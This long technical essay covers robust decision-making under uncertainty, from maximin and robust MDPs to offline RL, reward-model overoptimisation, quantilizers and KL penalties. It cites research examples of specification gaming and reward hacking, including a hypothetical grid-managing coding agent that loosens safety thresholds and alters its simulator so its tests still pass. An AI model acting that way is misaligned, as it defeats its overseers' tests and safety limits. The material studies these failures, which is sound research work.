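|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | risky | 7 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 6 | risky | 7 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 4 | safe | 5 | 5 |

The calculation still averages over luck. It takes the worst case only over the unknown probability, which is the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

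On each choice, the safe action earns 2 less than the risky one (29% less) if the estimate was right, and 1 more if the true probability is 0.4. If these are the only two possibilities, the safe action is better on average only when the chance that the true probability is 0.4 exceeds two-thirds, and someone who could state that chance would not need maximin.

The payoffs do not determine ε. If the designer allows every possible probability, the risky action's worst average payoff is zero, so under maximin the designer would choose a guaranteed penny instead. People often object to maximin because of this absurd result. A smaller set of probabilities avoids it, but somebody then has to justify that set.

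The answer also depends on how one measures a bad result. Minimax regret, a criterion that Varshney and Alemzadeh adapted for learned predictors, measures how far each action falls short of the best one available under the same model. At ε = 0.3, the safe action can fall short by 5, if the risky one was certain to succeed, while the risky action can fall short by only 1. Minimax regret therefore picks the risky action, as it does for every ε below 0.7. This criterion suits cases where a missed gain matters as much as a loss of the same size, while maximin makes more sense where a low result does lasting harm.

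### Robust optimisation

Many design problems have constraints that must hold whatever the true values are. Suppose a factory needs at least 100 kilograms of an ingredient that comes in 10-kilogram sacks, and each sack may be up to 1 kilogram short. If every sack is full, ten are enough. If every sack may be short, the factory needs twelve, because eleven sacks of 9 kilograms hold only 99. If at most three sacks can be short, it needs eleven.

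Robust optimisation is the general method for such problems. Let *x<sub>i</sub>* be the amounts to choose, none of them negative, and *a<sub>i</sub>* the uncertain yields. The requirement

$$\sum_i a_i x_i \ge b \quad \text{for every } a \in U$$

contains infinitely many constraints, one for each possible combination of yields. If each yield has its own range, from *â<sub>i</sub>* − δ<sub>*i*</sub> upwards, all of them reduce to one:

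$$\sum_i (\hat a_i - \delta_i)\,x_i \ge b$$

Ordinary optimisation software can solve this as easily as the nominal problem. The solution protects fully against errors inside the set, but it requires the extra one or two sacks.

A box, which gives each quantity its own range, includes the case where every quantity is at its worst at once. That is reasonable if one careless supplier filled all the sacks, but too cautious if the shortfalls are independent. An ellipsoid leaves out the corners of the box, where every quantity is at its extreme. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes both shapes for a program that learns from fixed records, when the value of each action is uncertain. The paper mainly uses an ellipsoid, sized to cover a chosen proportion of the sampled estimates.

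### Decisions in sequence

So far, each choice has been made only once. Engineers describe a series of choices with a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value *v(s)* of a state *s* is the expected total reward from there on under the best policy, with a reward *t* steps away multiplied by γ<sup>*t*</sup>, where γ is slightly less than 1. In 2005 Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui published methods for cases where the transition probabilities are uncertain. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces the idea back to 1973.

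If the set 𝒫<sub>*s,a*</sub> contains all the distributions *p* over next states *s′* that the designer considers possible after action *a* in state *s*, the robust Bellman equation is

$$v(s) = \max_a \,\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\bigl[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,v(s')\,\bigr]$$

Without the minimum, this is the standard equation for a process with known probabilities. *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (2022) states that the right-hand side is a contraction. A computer can therefore start from any guess for *v* and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, and each application multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

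For some sets of models, finding the worst case adds little computation. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses sets that contain every model within a certain distance of the nominal one. For these sets, the worst-case value is the ordinary value minus a penalty, which grows with the size of the set and with how much the values of the states differ.

Small errors matter more when a choice recurs. Suppose a machine earns 10 a day at full speed, with an estimated 3% chance each day of breaking down for good. At low speed it earns 7 and never breaks. With γ = 0.9, low speed is worth 7/0.1 = 70, and full speed with a daily breakdown chance *q* is worth

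$$v = \frac{10}{1 - 0.9\,(1-q)}$$

That is 78.7 for *q* = 0.03, but 69.0 for *q* = 0.05. The robust choice switches to low speed once the allowed error exceeds about 0.018, compared with 0.2 in the one-off choice. If the 3% estimate was right, switching to low speed loses about 11% of the value.

### Rectangularity

The Bellman equation takes the worst distribution separately for each state and action. This is correct only if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that any possible distribution at one state can occur together with any possible distribution at another. A looser version, s-rectangularity, lets the errors of different actions in the same state depend on each other, but keeps errors in different states independent.

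Errors often have a common cause. Suppose a delivery drone takes 10 minutes each way in still air, 15 against the wind and 8 with it. If the wind is steady but its direction is unknown, the worst round trip takes 23 minutes. A rectangular set includes a headwind on both legs, so the planner would allow 30 minutes, and the drone might carry a heavier battery than it needs.

Planners accept this extra caution because linked errors can make the problem very hard to solve. Grand-Clément shows that with a general uncertainty set, even finding the worst-case value of one given policy can be NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that always works. The proof encodes the well-known hard problem of deciding whether a network has a closed route that visits every point exactly once. But such proofs rely on artificial cases, and *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*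 (2025) argues that they need very large sets and that a small set with a single limit on the total error is much easier to handle.

Rectangularity also affects learning. One of Grand-Clément's examples is essentially a choice between two levers, where one always leads to a reward, the other never does, and nobody knows which is which. A policy without memory can do no better than pull each lever half the time, while a policy with memory can try one and choose correctly from then on. With γ = 0.9, the policy with memory is worth about 4.3, compared with 2.4 for the one without.

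Adding the intermediate models to the set brings in one in which both levers work half the time. Under that model there is nothing to learn, so the guarantee falls to 2.4 for any policy. For rectangular sets that include all such intermediate models, a policy without memory is always among the best. This makes the solution simple to compute and store, but the guarantee does not account for what the machine could have learned along the way.

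### Balls of distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation applies the worst-case idea to the probability distribution behind a data set. Ordinary training treats the examples' distribution *P̂* as correct. The robust version minimises the worst average loss over all distributions *Q* within a distance ρ of it:

$$\min_h \;\max_{Q:\;D(Q,\hat P)\,\le\,\rho} \;\mathbb{E}_Q\,[L(h(X),Y)]$$

A common choice for *D* is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over all outcomes of *Q* ln(*Q*/*P̂*). For the risky action, the distribution that succeeds with probability 0.5 has a divergence of 0.087 from the estimate of 0.7. The robust choice therefore switches to the safe action when ρ exceeds 0.087. At ρ = ln(1/0.3) ≈ 1.2, the ball contains the distribution in which the risky action never succeeds, and the method becomes maximin.

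*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) finds the same limit in sequential problems. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect reward. When the radius reaches the logarithm of 1/*p*, where *p* is the smallest transition probability, the task reduces to a search for the worst possible path. With a sufficiently small radius, the robust version needs the same order of data as ordinary reinforcement learning, although it may still collect less reward.

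KL balls have a serious limitation because they allow for errors in the frequencies of observed outcomes but exclude outcomes that never occur in the data. Any distribution that gives such an outcome positive probability is infinitely far away, so no ball of finite radius contains that distribution. Other distances, such as the Wasserstein distance, measure how far the data points would have to move, so the ball can include distributions with new outcomes near the observed ones. Someone must then decide what counts as near, which is not obvious for a photograph or a medical record.

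### How large the set should be

Data can determine the size of the set if the conditions of use match the conditions in which they were collected. Grand-Clément gives the basic result, in which *P*<sup>0</sup> is the true model, *z\** the worst-case value that the robust calculation promises, and π the policy it selects:

$$\Pr\bigl(\text{value of } \pi \text{ under } P^0 \ge z^*\bigr) \;\ge\; \Pr\bigl(P^0 \in U\bigr)$$

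If a set contains the truth 95% of the time, a guarantee based on it therefore holds at least 95% of the time. Suppose the estimate of 0.7 comes from 14 successes in 20 trials. The usual approximate 95% interval extends slightly more than 0.20 to each side, so the robust choice is the safe action. With 21 successes in 30 trials, the interval extends 0.16, and the robust choice is the risky action. But a 90% interval for the original 20 trials extends only 0.17, which also makes the risky action the robust choice. Someone still has to make a judgement, but they now choose a confidence level, for which there are at least some conventions, instead of ε.

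Forecast errors often vary with conditions, so one fixed radius may be too large on calm days and too small on turbulent ones. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains a network to predict the radius. For a forecast error *e* and a radius ρ, part of the training loss is

$$\ell_\tau(e,\rho) = \bigl(\tau - \mathbf{1}\{e \le \rho\}\bigr)(e-\rho)$$

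With τ = 0.95, each unit by which the error exceeds the radius adds 0.95 to the loss, while each unit of unnecessary radius adds 0.05. The average loss is lowest when 95% of errors fall within the radius. Training also penalises large radii and accounts for the quality of the resulting decisions. These additions probably reduce needless caution, but they can pull the radius away from the 95% level, which makes it harder to interpret.

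Developers of robust reinforcement learning more often choose the radius by experiment. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) trained controllers to balance a pole, using radii of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 measured in total variation distance (the quantity called ε in the example of the risky action). It then tested them with disturbed controls, a different pushing force or a different pole length. Controllers trained with too small a radius did well on the undisturbed task but deteriorated sharply after these changes, and the benefit of a larger radius levelled off between 0.4 and 0.6. The experiment supports a moderate radius for those disturbances, but it can't show what radius other disturbances would need. Since 0.6 was the largest radius in this comparison, it also doesn't show where more caution starts to do harm.

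Large problems have too many states to specify a set of distributions for each one. Developers may instead train a second network to disturb the controller as harmfully as it can. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as practical for continuous control, but notes that it provides no formal certificate of robustness. The controller has only been trained against the disturbances that the second network found.

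### When the truth lies outside the set

The guarantee holds only if the true model is in the set, though the loss may be small if the true model is just outside it. With ε = 0.1, maximin chooses the risky action, which has a guaranteed average of at least 6. If the true probability is 0.55, the average is 5.5, which is below the guarantee but still better than the safe action. At 0.4, the average is only 4. In sequential problems, a small error beyond the set can do more harm because it recurs at every step.

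An outcome missing from the model is more dangerous than a probability slightly out of range. Suppose the risky action also has a 2% chance of losing 100. Its average falls from 7 to 4.86, below that of the safe action, and no value of ε represents this possibility. A designer who set ε = 0.3 would avoid the loss, but only because they had chosen the safe action for another reason.

Enlarging the set can also do harm by accident, because it pushes the designer towards the safe action even when that action carries the overlooked loss. Worst-case methods favour actions whose consequences look certain in the model, and consequences may look certain only because nobody examined the action closely. None of these calculations shows when reality lies outside the set, so a designer who relies on one also needs a way to detect this.

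### Robust decision making

Under deep uncertainty, the parties can't agree on a set of models. Robust decision making, which Lempert and his co-authors developed at RAND, starts from candidate plans instead. Analysts run each plan through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. They revise the plan to deal with those failures, run it again, and let the parties compare what remains.

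In the example of the risky action, suppose that both the probability *p* and the size *w* of the payoff are in dispute. Instead of asking anyone to estimate *p*, the analyst tries seven values of it, from 0.3 to 0.9, with five values of *w*, from 6 to 14 in steps of 2. The risky action does worse than the safe one in 15 of these 35 scenarios, including all eight in which *p* is at most 0.6 and *w* is at most 8. People who disagree about the most likely future can now discuss a narrower question, such as whether this combination of low *p* and low *w* is plausible enough to justify a small trial before they commit themselves.

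The share of failures, 15 out of 35, depends on which values the analyst chose to try, so it is not a probability. The parties can consider probabilities at the end. If the payoff is 10, for example, they only need to decide whether *p* is above or below 0.5, which is easier than agreeing on an exact value.

This approach tolerates disagreement better than maximin does, but it doesn't produce a single best answer, and the parties still have to decide which failures they can accept. It also explores only futures the simulation can generate. For example, a model that leaves out twisting motion would not have revealed the problem with the Tacoma Narrows bridge, however many times it was run.

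### Info-gap theory and the objection to it

Info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, turns the maximin calculation around. Instead of fixing the size of the set, the designer states the lowest acceptable result and asks how wrong the estimate could be before an action fails to reach it. Let *U*(α) be the set of models within a distance α of the estimate and *f*<sub>min</sub> the lowest acceptable payoff. The robustness of action *x* is

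$$\hat\alpha(x) = \max\Bigl\{\alpha : \min_{u \in U(\alpha)} f(x,u) \ge f_{\min}\Bigr\}$$

The risky action has a robustness of 0.2 if the average must be at least 5, and 0.1 if it must be at least 6. The safe action can withstand any error if 5 is enough, but it never reaches 6. The designer doesn't have to choose ε and can see how robustness falls as the required average rises. A gain margin works in much the same way.

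Advocates of info-gap decision theory recommend it for severe uncertainty. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects that the method covers only values near the estimate, which may be far from the truth when uncertainty is severe. In *A Bird's View of Info-Gap Decision Theory* (2010), he shows that the theory's robustness measure is a known quantity, the stability radius, and that this is a case of Wald's maximin model.

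Suppose an unknown quantity may lie anywhere from 0 to 1,000, and the best estimate is 10. One plan works from 5 to 15, and another from 7 to 1,000. Info-gap theory ranks the first plan higher because its nearest failure is 5 away from the estimate rather than 3, even though the second plan works over almost the entire range. The first plan can still be a reasonable choice if there is good reason to trust the estimate to within 5. But the method can't show that the estimate is that accurate, and without such evidence the ranking depends on an estimate known to be poor. The objection is therefore sound under severe uncertainty, but for modest errors around a tested model, the distance to the nearest failure is as useful as any other margin.

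### Adaptive pathways on the Thames

All these methods are used to find a decision that will hold up for a long time. Planners who can act in stages may do better with an approach called adaptive pathways, in which they choose only the next step, list the later steps that would still be possible, and decide which observations should trigger a change.

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan for London's flood defences, including the Thames Barrier, is a prominent example. The Environment Agency's review of the plan, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), describes several possible pathways and a framework for switching between them. According to Climate London (2021), these alternatives let the plan cope with more than 4 metres of sea-level rise. Building for 4 metres now would follow the maximin rule, but most of the money might be wasted if the sea rises by only one metre.

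The barrier can stop giving adequate protection before the sea is high enough to pass over it. The Environment Agency explains that the gates will have to close more often as the sea rises, which leaves less opportunity for maintenance and makes them less reliable. If the walls upstream were higher, the gates could stay open for larger tides and close less often, which would leave more time to decide on a replacement.

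The Environment Agency checks the sea level, the condition of the defences and other indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. In one such check, reported in the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021), the sea in the estuary was found to have risen by an average of 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018, compared with 1.43 over the whole period from 1911.

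The Environment Agency then changed the plan. Its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports that the deadline for raising the upstream defences moved from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing the barrier's successor moved from 2050 to 2040. The original plan had favoured two options, upgrading the barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. A new economic review found that the costs and benefits of all the options were much closer together, so the agency decided to keep every option open until the final choice. It could act on that finding because it had not committed to one design in 2012.

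Flexibility helps only if the warning comes early enough to act on. In August 2026, Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the Thames Barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because its gates are closing more often than anticipated. The engineering institution IET puts the reported cost at £20 billion or more. These are press accounts of what officials believe, and the published plan still schedules the replacement for 2070, 30 years after choosing it in 2040. With the same lead time, a replacement in 2060 would require a decision by 2030. A replacement in 2050 would have required a decision by 2020, a year before the Environment Agency published the findings of its first ten-year review.

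## Objectives that penalise reliance on uncertain estimates

The planners on the Thames compared a handful of options, but a computer may compare millions. An option can rank first because it is good or because the model overestimates it, and large overestimates become more likely as the number of options grows. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that if people choose the option with the highest estimate, it will on average be worth less than that estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero.

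### The optimizer's curse

Suppose 100 options are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The expected value of the highest estimate is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} 100\,z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{99}\,dz \approx 2.5$$

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative distribution. Someone who picks the best-looking option expects 2.5 and gets 0. With three options the excess is 0.85 and with thirty it is about 2, according to textbook figures that *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a *Correction to* their paper, replaced some simulated figures but confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart. Software developers meet the same problem when they score many models on one validation set and keep the winner, an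 example in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026).

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. If true values vary around a mean μ with variance τ², and an estimate *x* has error variance σ², the best guess at the true value is

$$\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(x-\mu)$$

With μ = 0 and both variances equal to 1, the best of 100 options looks worth about 3.5 but is really worth half that. The correction shrinks every estimate by the same proportion, so the same option still ranks first. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate and need not lead to a bad decision.

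Choosing the option with the highest estimate leads to worse decisions when some estimates are much less certain than others. Suppose there are 100 worthless options, each estimated with a standard error of 1, and one option truly worth 1, estimated with a standard error of only 0.1. At least one worthless option will almost certainly look better than the good one. If the chooser first subtracts three standard errors from every estimate, the good option scores about 0.7, and a worthless one beats it only about 1% of the time. However, this penalty can also reject better options. An option truly worth 3 but estimated with a standard error of 1 would lose to the option worth 1 about three times in four.

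### Learning from fixed records

Offline reinforcement learning trains a program on records of past decisions, such as hospital treatments, without letting it try actions itself. Overestimates build up because the value of each state includes the value of the best action in the next state, so errors carry back from later states to earlier ones. If every state offered 100 actions like the worthless options above, a program with a discount factor of 0.9 would value each state at 2.5/(1 − 0.9) = 25 instead of 0. A program that can act will try the overrated actions and correct its estimates, but an offline program has only the records, and its largest errors tend to be about actions that rarely appear in them.

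The usual remedy is pessimism, which here means a penalty on the estimated reward $\hat r$ for taking action *a* in state *s*:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

*u* measures the uncertainty about that state and action, and λ sets how much the uncertainty counts.

A short argument explains why this helps. Let *V*(π) be the true value of a policy π, $\hat V(\pi)$ the value that the model predicts, and *E*(π) the total penalty that π collects. Assume that the prediction is never wrong by more than *E*(π). If $\hat\pi$ is the policy with the highest penalised value, then for any other policy π

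$$V(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat V(\hat\pi) - E(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat V(\pi) - E(\pi) \;\ge\; V(\pi) - 2E(\pi)$$

The outer steps use the assumption about errors, and the middle step holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest penalised value. So if the records cover a competent doctor's decisions well, the program will do nearly as well as that doctor, even if the records contain nothing about strange treatments. Without the penalty, the same reasoning gives only the lower bound *V*(π) − *E*(π) − *E*($\hat\pi$). The last term can be very large, because an unpenalised search favours policies that the model overestimates.

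Three methods from 2020 made this approach popular. MOPO trains several neural networks to predict what happens next and how uncertain each prediction is, and uses the largest of those uncertainties as *u*. MOReL also trains several networks, but where they disagree too much, its model moves the program to a final state with a very low reward. CQL uses no model of the environment. It learns the values of actions with an extra term in its loss function that pushes values down in general and back up for actions in the records.

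In practice, nobody can check that *u* covers the real error. Because the networks learn from the same records, they may all give the same wrong answer, which makes the penalty small where it should be large. Pessimism also limits what a program can achieve when the records are poor. Suppose one treatment is known to be worth 5 per use, and another is equally likely to be worth 10 on every use or 0 on every use. Over ten uses, a pessimistic program uses only the known treatment and earns 50. A program that tries the other treatment once and then uses whichever is better earns 72.5 on average and never less than 45.

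Recent research has therefore split over whether an explicit penalty is necessary. The 2026 work on ellipsoidal uncertainty sets from the last section continues the pessimistic approach, with an attempt to describe the uncertainty more accurately. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) instead combines an ensemble of models with a policy whose memory lets it adapt during use. The paper includes a proof that this Bayesian approach has an advantage in some cases, but the proof doesn't establish which approach is better for a given set of records. Learning during use is also only an option where a bad trial is tolerable, so the case for a penalty is stronger in surgery than in a video game.

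### When the reward is wrong

Pessimism about the environment doesn't help if the program predicts every outcome correctly but pursues the wrong ones. This is a common problem in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, although those scores are only a proxy for what people want.

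Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when developers optimise such a proxy too hard. Human judgements were too expensive for this, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model generates *n* answers and the smaller reward model picks one.

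To measure how far a trained policy π had moved from its starting point π<sub>0</sub>, they used the KL divergence from the last section, $D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$. For best-of-*n* it is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 5.9 for *n* = 1,000. With *d* for the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed the curves

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{RL} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

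where α and β depend on the training method and on the proxy's size and training data. Under both methods the gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy's score goes on rising. For best-of-*n* the peak is at *d* = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The team chose the best-of-*n* formula from data up to *n* = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards.

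The optimizer's curse alone can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the Bayesian formula above would apply, and a higher proxy score would always mean a higher expected gold score. The gold score would tend to fall short of the proxy score, but further optimisation wouldn't lower the expected gold score. Since the gold score fell, the errors must either have a different distribution or depend on the kind of answer. For instance, a proxy might overrate long answers, and training would then make answers longer until they became worse.

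Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons made little difference. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise more. The experiment compares one model's scores with another's, so the gap from human judgement could be larger or smaller. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train the language model directly on preferences, so leaving out the separate reward model doesn't avoid overoptimisation.

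Gao and his colleagues did not find a clear rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K*, they argue that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\;K\}}$$

Ten times as many comparisons then justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence, and a larger increase risks overoptimisation. The test of the data term used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Over that range, √(ln *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons, rises by only 40%.

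The formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in peak scores when the labels were noise-free, and about 95 to 96% when they were noisy. Growth in proportion to *M* or √*M* fitted far worse, but plain ln *M* fitted almost as well as the formula, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The evidence for very slow growth is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The judge was again a model rather than a person.

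### From a lower score to a catastrophe

A lower gold score may mean only that an answer is badly written. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when optimising a proxy would instead lead to disaster. They imagine a coding agent that manages a power grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. An agent acting at random would be very unlikely to do this, so the danger in this example comes from the agent's competence.

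Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that the proxy must contain about the true reward. Let *V*<sup>†</sup> be the lowest acceptable value, ε the value to expect from optimising an arbitrary goal (plus a small allowance for variation), and *p* the highest chance that even a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome. The minimum, in bits, is

$$\frac{1}{p}\left[V^{\dagger}\log_2\frac{V^{\dagger}}{\varepsilon} + (1-V^{\dagger})\log_2\frac{1-V^{\dagger}}{1-\varepsilon}\right]$$

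With *V*<sup>†</sup> = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and *p* = one in a million, this comes to about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which is easy to supply. Marklund and his co-authors expect far more extreme values in reality, because an outcome is a whole future history. They estimate that the power-grid agent might need millions or billions of terabytes. The theorem makes the argument precise, but nobody has measured ε or *p* for a real system, so we can't yet use it to calculate how much information a safe objective needs.

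The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. People and neural networks generalise between similar outcomes, and a second theorem allows for this only in a simplified form. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), by the same researchers, refines what counts as a disaster. It compares the value of deploying no agent with the usually far lower value of a future unrelated to human preferences, and interprets catastrophe as undoing the benefits of past human activity.

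More encouragingly, they also show that under mild conditions there is always some proxy, even one with very little information, that improves on the starting point if the agent optimises it weakly enough. The practical question is therefore how to optimise weakly.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2015. It starts from a base distribution *D* of actions that people consider reasonably safe, such as actions a human might take. It ranks these actions by estimated utility and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, so with *q* = 0.01 it picks from the top 1%.

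Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the proof of its main guarantee. An action in the top fraction becomes at most 1/*q* times as likely as before, and other actions drop out. If *Q* is the quantilizer's distribution, then *Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q* for every action *a*. Let *c*(*a*) be a cost that the utility function overlooks, which may be zero but never negative. Then

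$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}{q}$$

The designer can limit the expected cost without knowing which actions are harmful. Suppose one in a million human-like trading plans would cause a market crash costing 100 million. Picking plans at random from the base distribution has an expected cost of 100, so a 0.01-quantilizer has an expected cost of at most 10,000. If a plan that causes the crash is also the most profitable, a program that maximises profit will choose it every time.

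Taylor also proved that no other strategy does better if the designer knows only a limit on the base distribution's expected harm. If a strategy makes some action more than 1/*q* times as likely as the base distribution does, all of the harm could come from that action.

The guarantee weakens quickly when decisions repeat. If a 0.1-quantilizer makes ten decisions, a particular sequence of actions can become 10<sup>10</sup> times as likely as under the base distribution. A designer can instead rank complete plans, but then needs a trustworthy distribution over them. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, also warns that much depends on the choice of base distribution. People do some harmful things fairly often, and a quantilizer can make those more frequent.

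Carey points out that the proof also requires an upper limit on how good the overlooked effects of an action can be. Without one, a few actions with very good side effects could make the base distribution look harmless on average while the top fraction contains only harmful actions.

He tried the idea on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. A one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the real aim was to travel. A car earned reward for moving right instead of reaching the finish. A pinball program earned reward for its score, although trapping the ball between two bumpers counted as cheating. Programs that maximised the reward exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better than those programs. Compared with plain imitation of the human players, a quantilizer was clearly better only in the robot task with *q* = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other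 two tasks. The mathematical guarantee applied only in the pinball task. It does not carry over exactly, because the quantilizers were networks trained on a limited number of recorded games and so only approximated *Q*.

Best-of-*n* sampling is a similar method that developers already use. It makes any answer at most *n* times as likely as it would be in a single sample, so it multiplies the expected harm by at most *n*. At *n* = 1,000, this bound allows expected harm to rise up to a thousandfold, so it is consistent with the decline that Gao and his colleagues observed.

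### Penalties for departing from a trusted policy

In RLHF, developers more commonly use a softer limit. They train the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where *U* is the proxy reward and π<sub>0</sub> the language model before this training. The best policy for this objective gives each answer *x* a probability proportional to π<sub>0</sub>(*x*)*e*<sup>*U*(*x*)/β</sup>. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as Bayes' rule, with π<sub>0</sub> as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early. It did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they suspected that this result was sensitive to the training settings.

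The divergence is an average, so a policy can depart from π<sub>0</sub> enormously on a few answers at little cost. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this defeats the penalty when the reward error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are rare but not rare enough. Suppose the chance of an error above *t* is 1/*t*², so that one answer in a million has an error above 1,000. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like π<sub>0</sub>, raises its average reward by at least 10. Its divergence is only

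$$0.01\,\ln\frac{0.01}{0.000001} + 0.99\,\ln 0.99 \approx 0.08$$

If it instead gives answers with an error above a million once in 100,000 times, it gains at least as much with a divergence of about 0.00015. A stricter penalty only makes the exploited answers rarer and more extreme. Average quality hardly changes, because nearly all answers are the same as before. If the error were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising its average by 10 would require a divergence of 50. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 can't use the trick, because it can make the one-in-a-million answers at most ten times as frequent, not 10,000 times.

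Kwa and his colleagues also proved that weakening the penalty leads to ever higher true quality if the error is light-tailed (like the normal distribution) and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit. They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found no clear ones. For example, the scores of 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model were roughly normal. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores, but the best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a divergence of about 13 for a gain of about 0.02.

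So heavy tails are probably not the main danger with reward models of that kind. But the team doubts that real errors are independent of quality, and rewards from other sources, such as profits, may well be heavy-tailed. Capping the reward prevents unlimited gains, though answers that reach the cap by mistake still score as highly as good ones.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen et al., 2024) identifies a different weakness. The trusted policy is usually a learned imitation of people, and a careful imitator won't rule out behaviour without a reason. Suppose a Bayesian imitator assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the theory that people follow some strange plan in a new situation. A policy that always follows this plan then has a divergence from the imitator of at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9, however long the plan is. But a real person might never follow the plan, in which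 case the divergence from that person's policy would be infinite.

The paper proposes a pessimistic imitator, which keeps every theory of the person that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these theories assigns to it. Suppose three theories assign three actions the probabilities (0.7, 0.3, 0), (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). The imitator then uses 0.5, 0.1 and 0, which add up to 0.6, and it asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.4. As long as the true theory is among those kept, no action gets more probability than the person would give it, so the penalty is at least as strict as one based on the person. The aim is to avoid anything the person might never do, rather than only what the imitator knows people would never do. The paper acknowledges that there may be no policy close to such an imitator, and that the system may go on needing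 human help.

### Pessimistic and cautious Bayesian agents

Cohen and Marcus Hutter had already applied the same idea to models of the world in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent keeps a set of world models that fit its experience and chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward (the maximin rule). For any event that has never happened, there is a model that fits all past experience but predicts no further reward once the event occurs. If such models are simple enough to be in the agent's set, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will avoid causing the event, even if no designer thought of it. Because pessimism discourages exploration, the agent can hand decisions to a human mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. The agent is a mathematical ideal that would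 need far more computation than any computer can supply.

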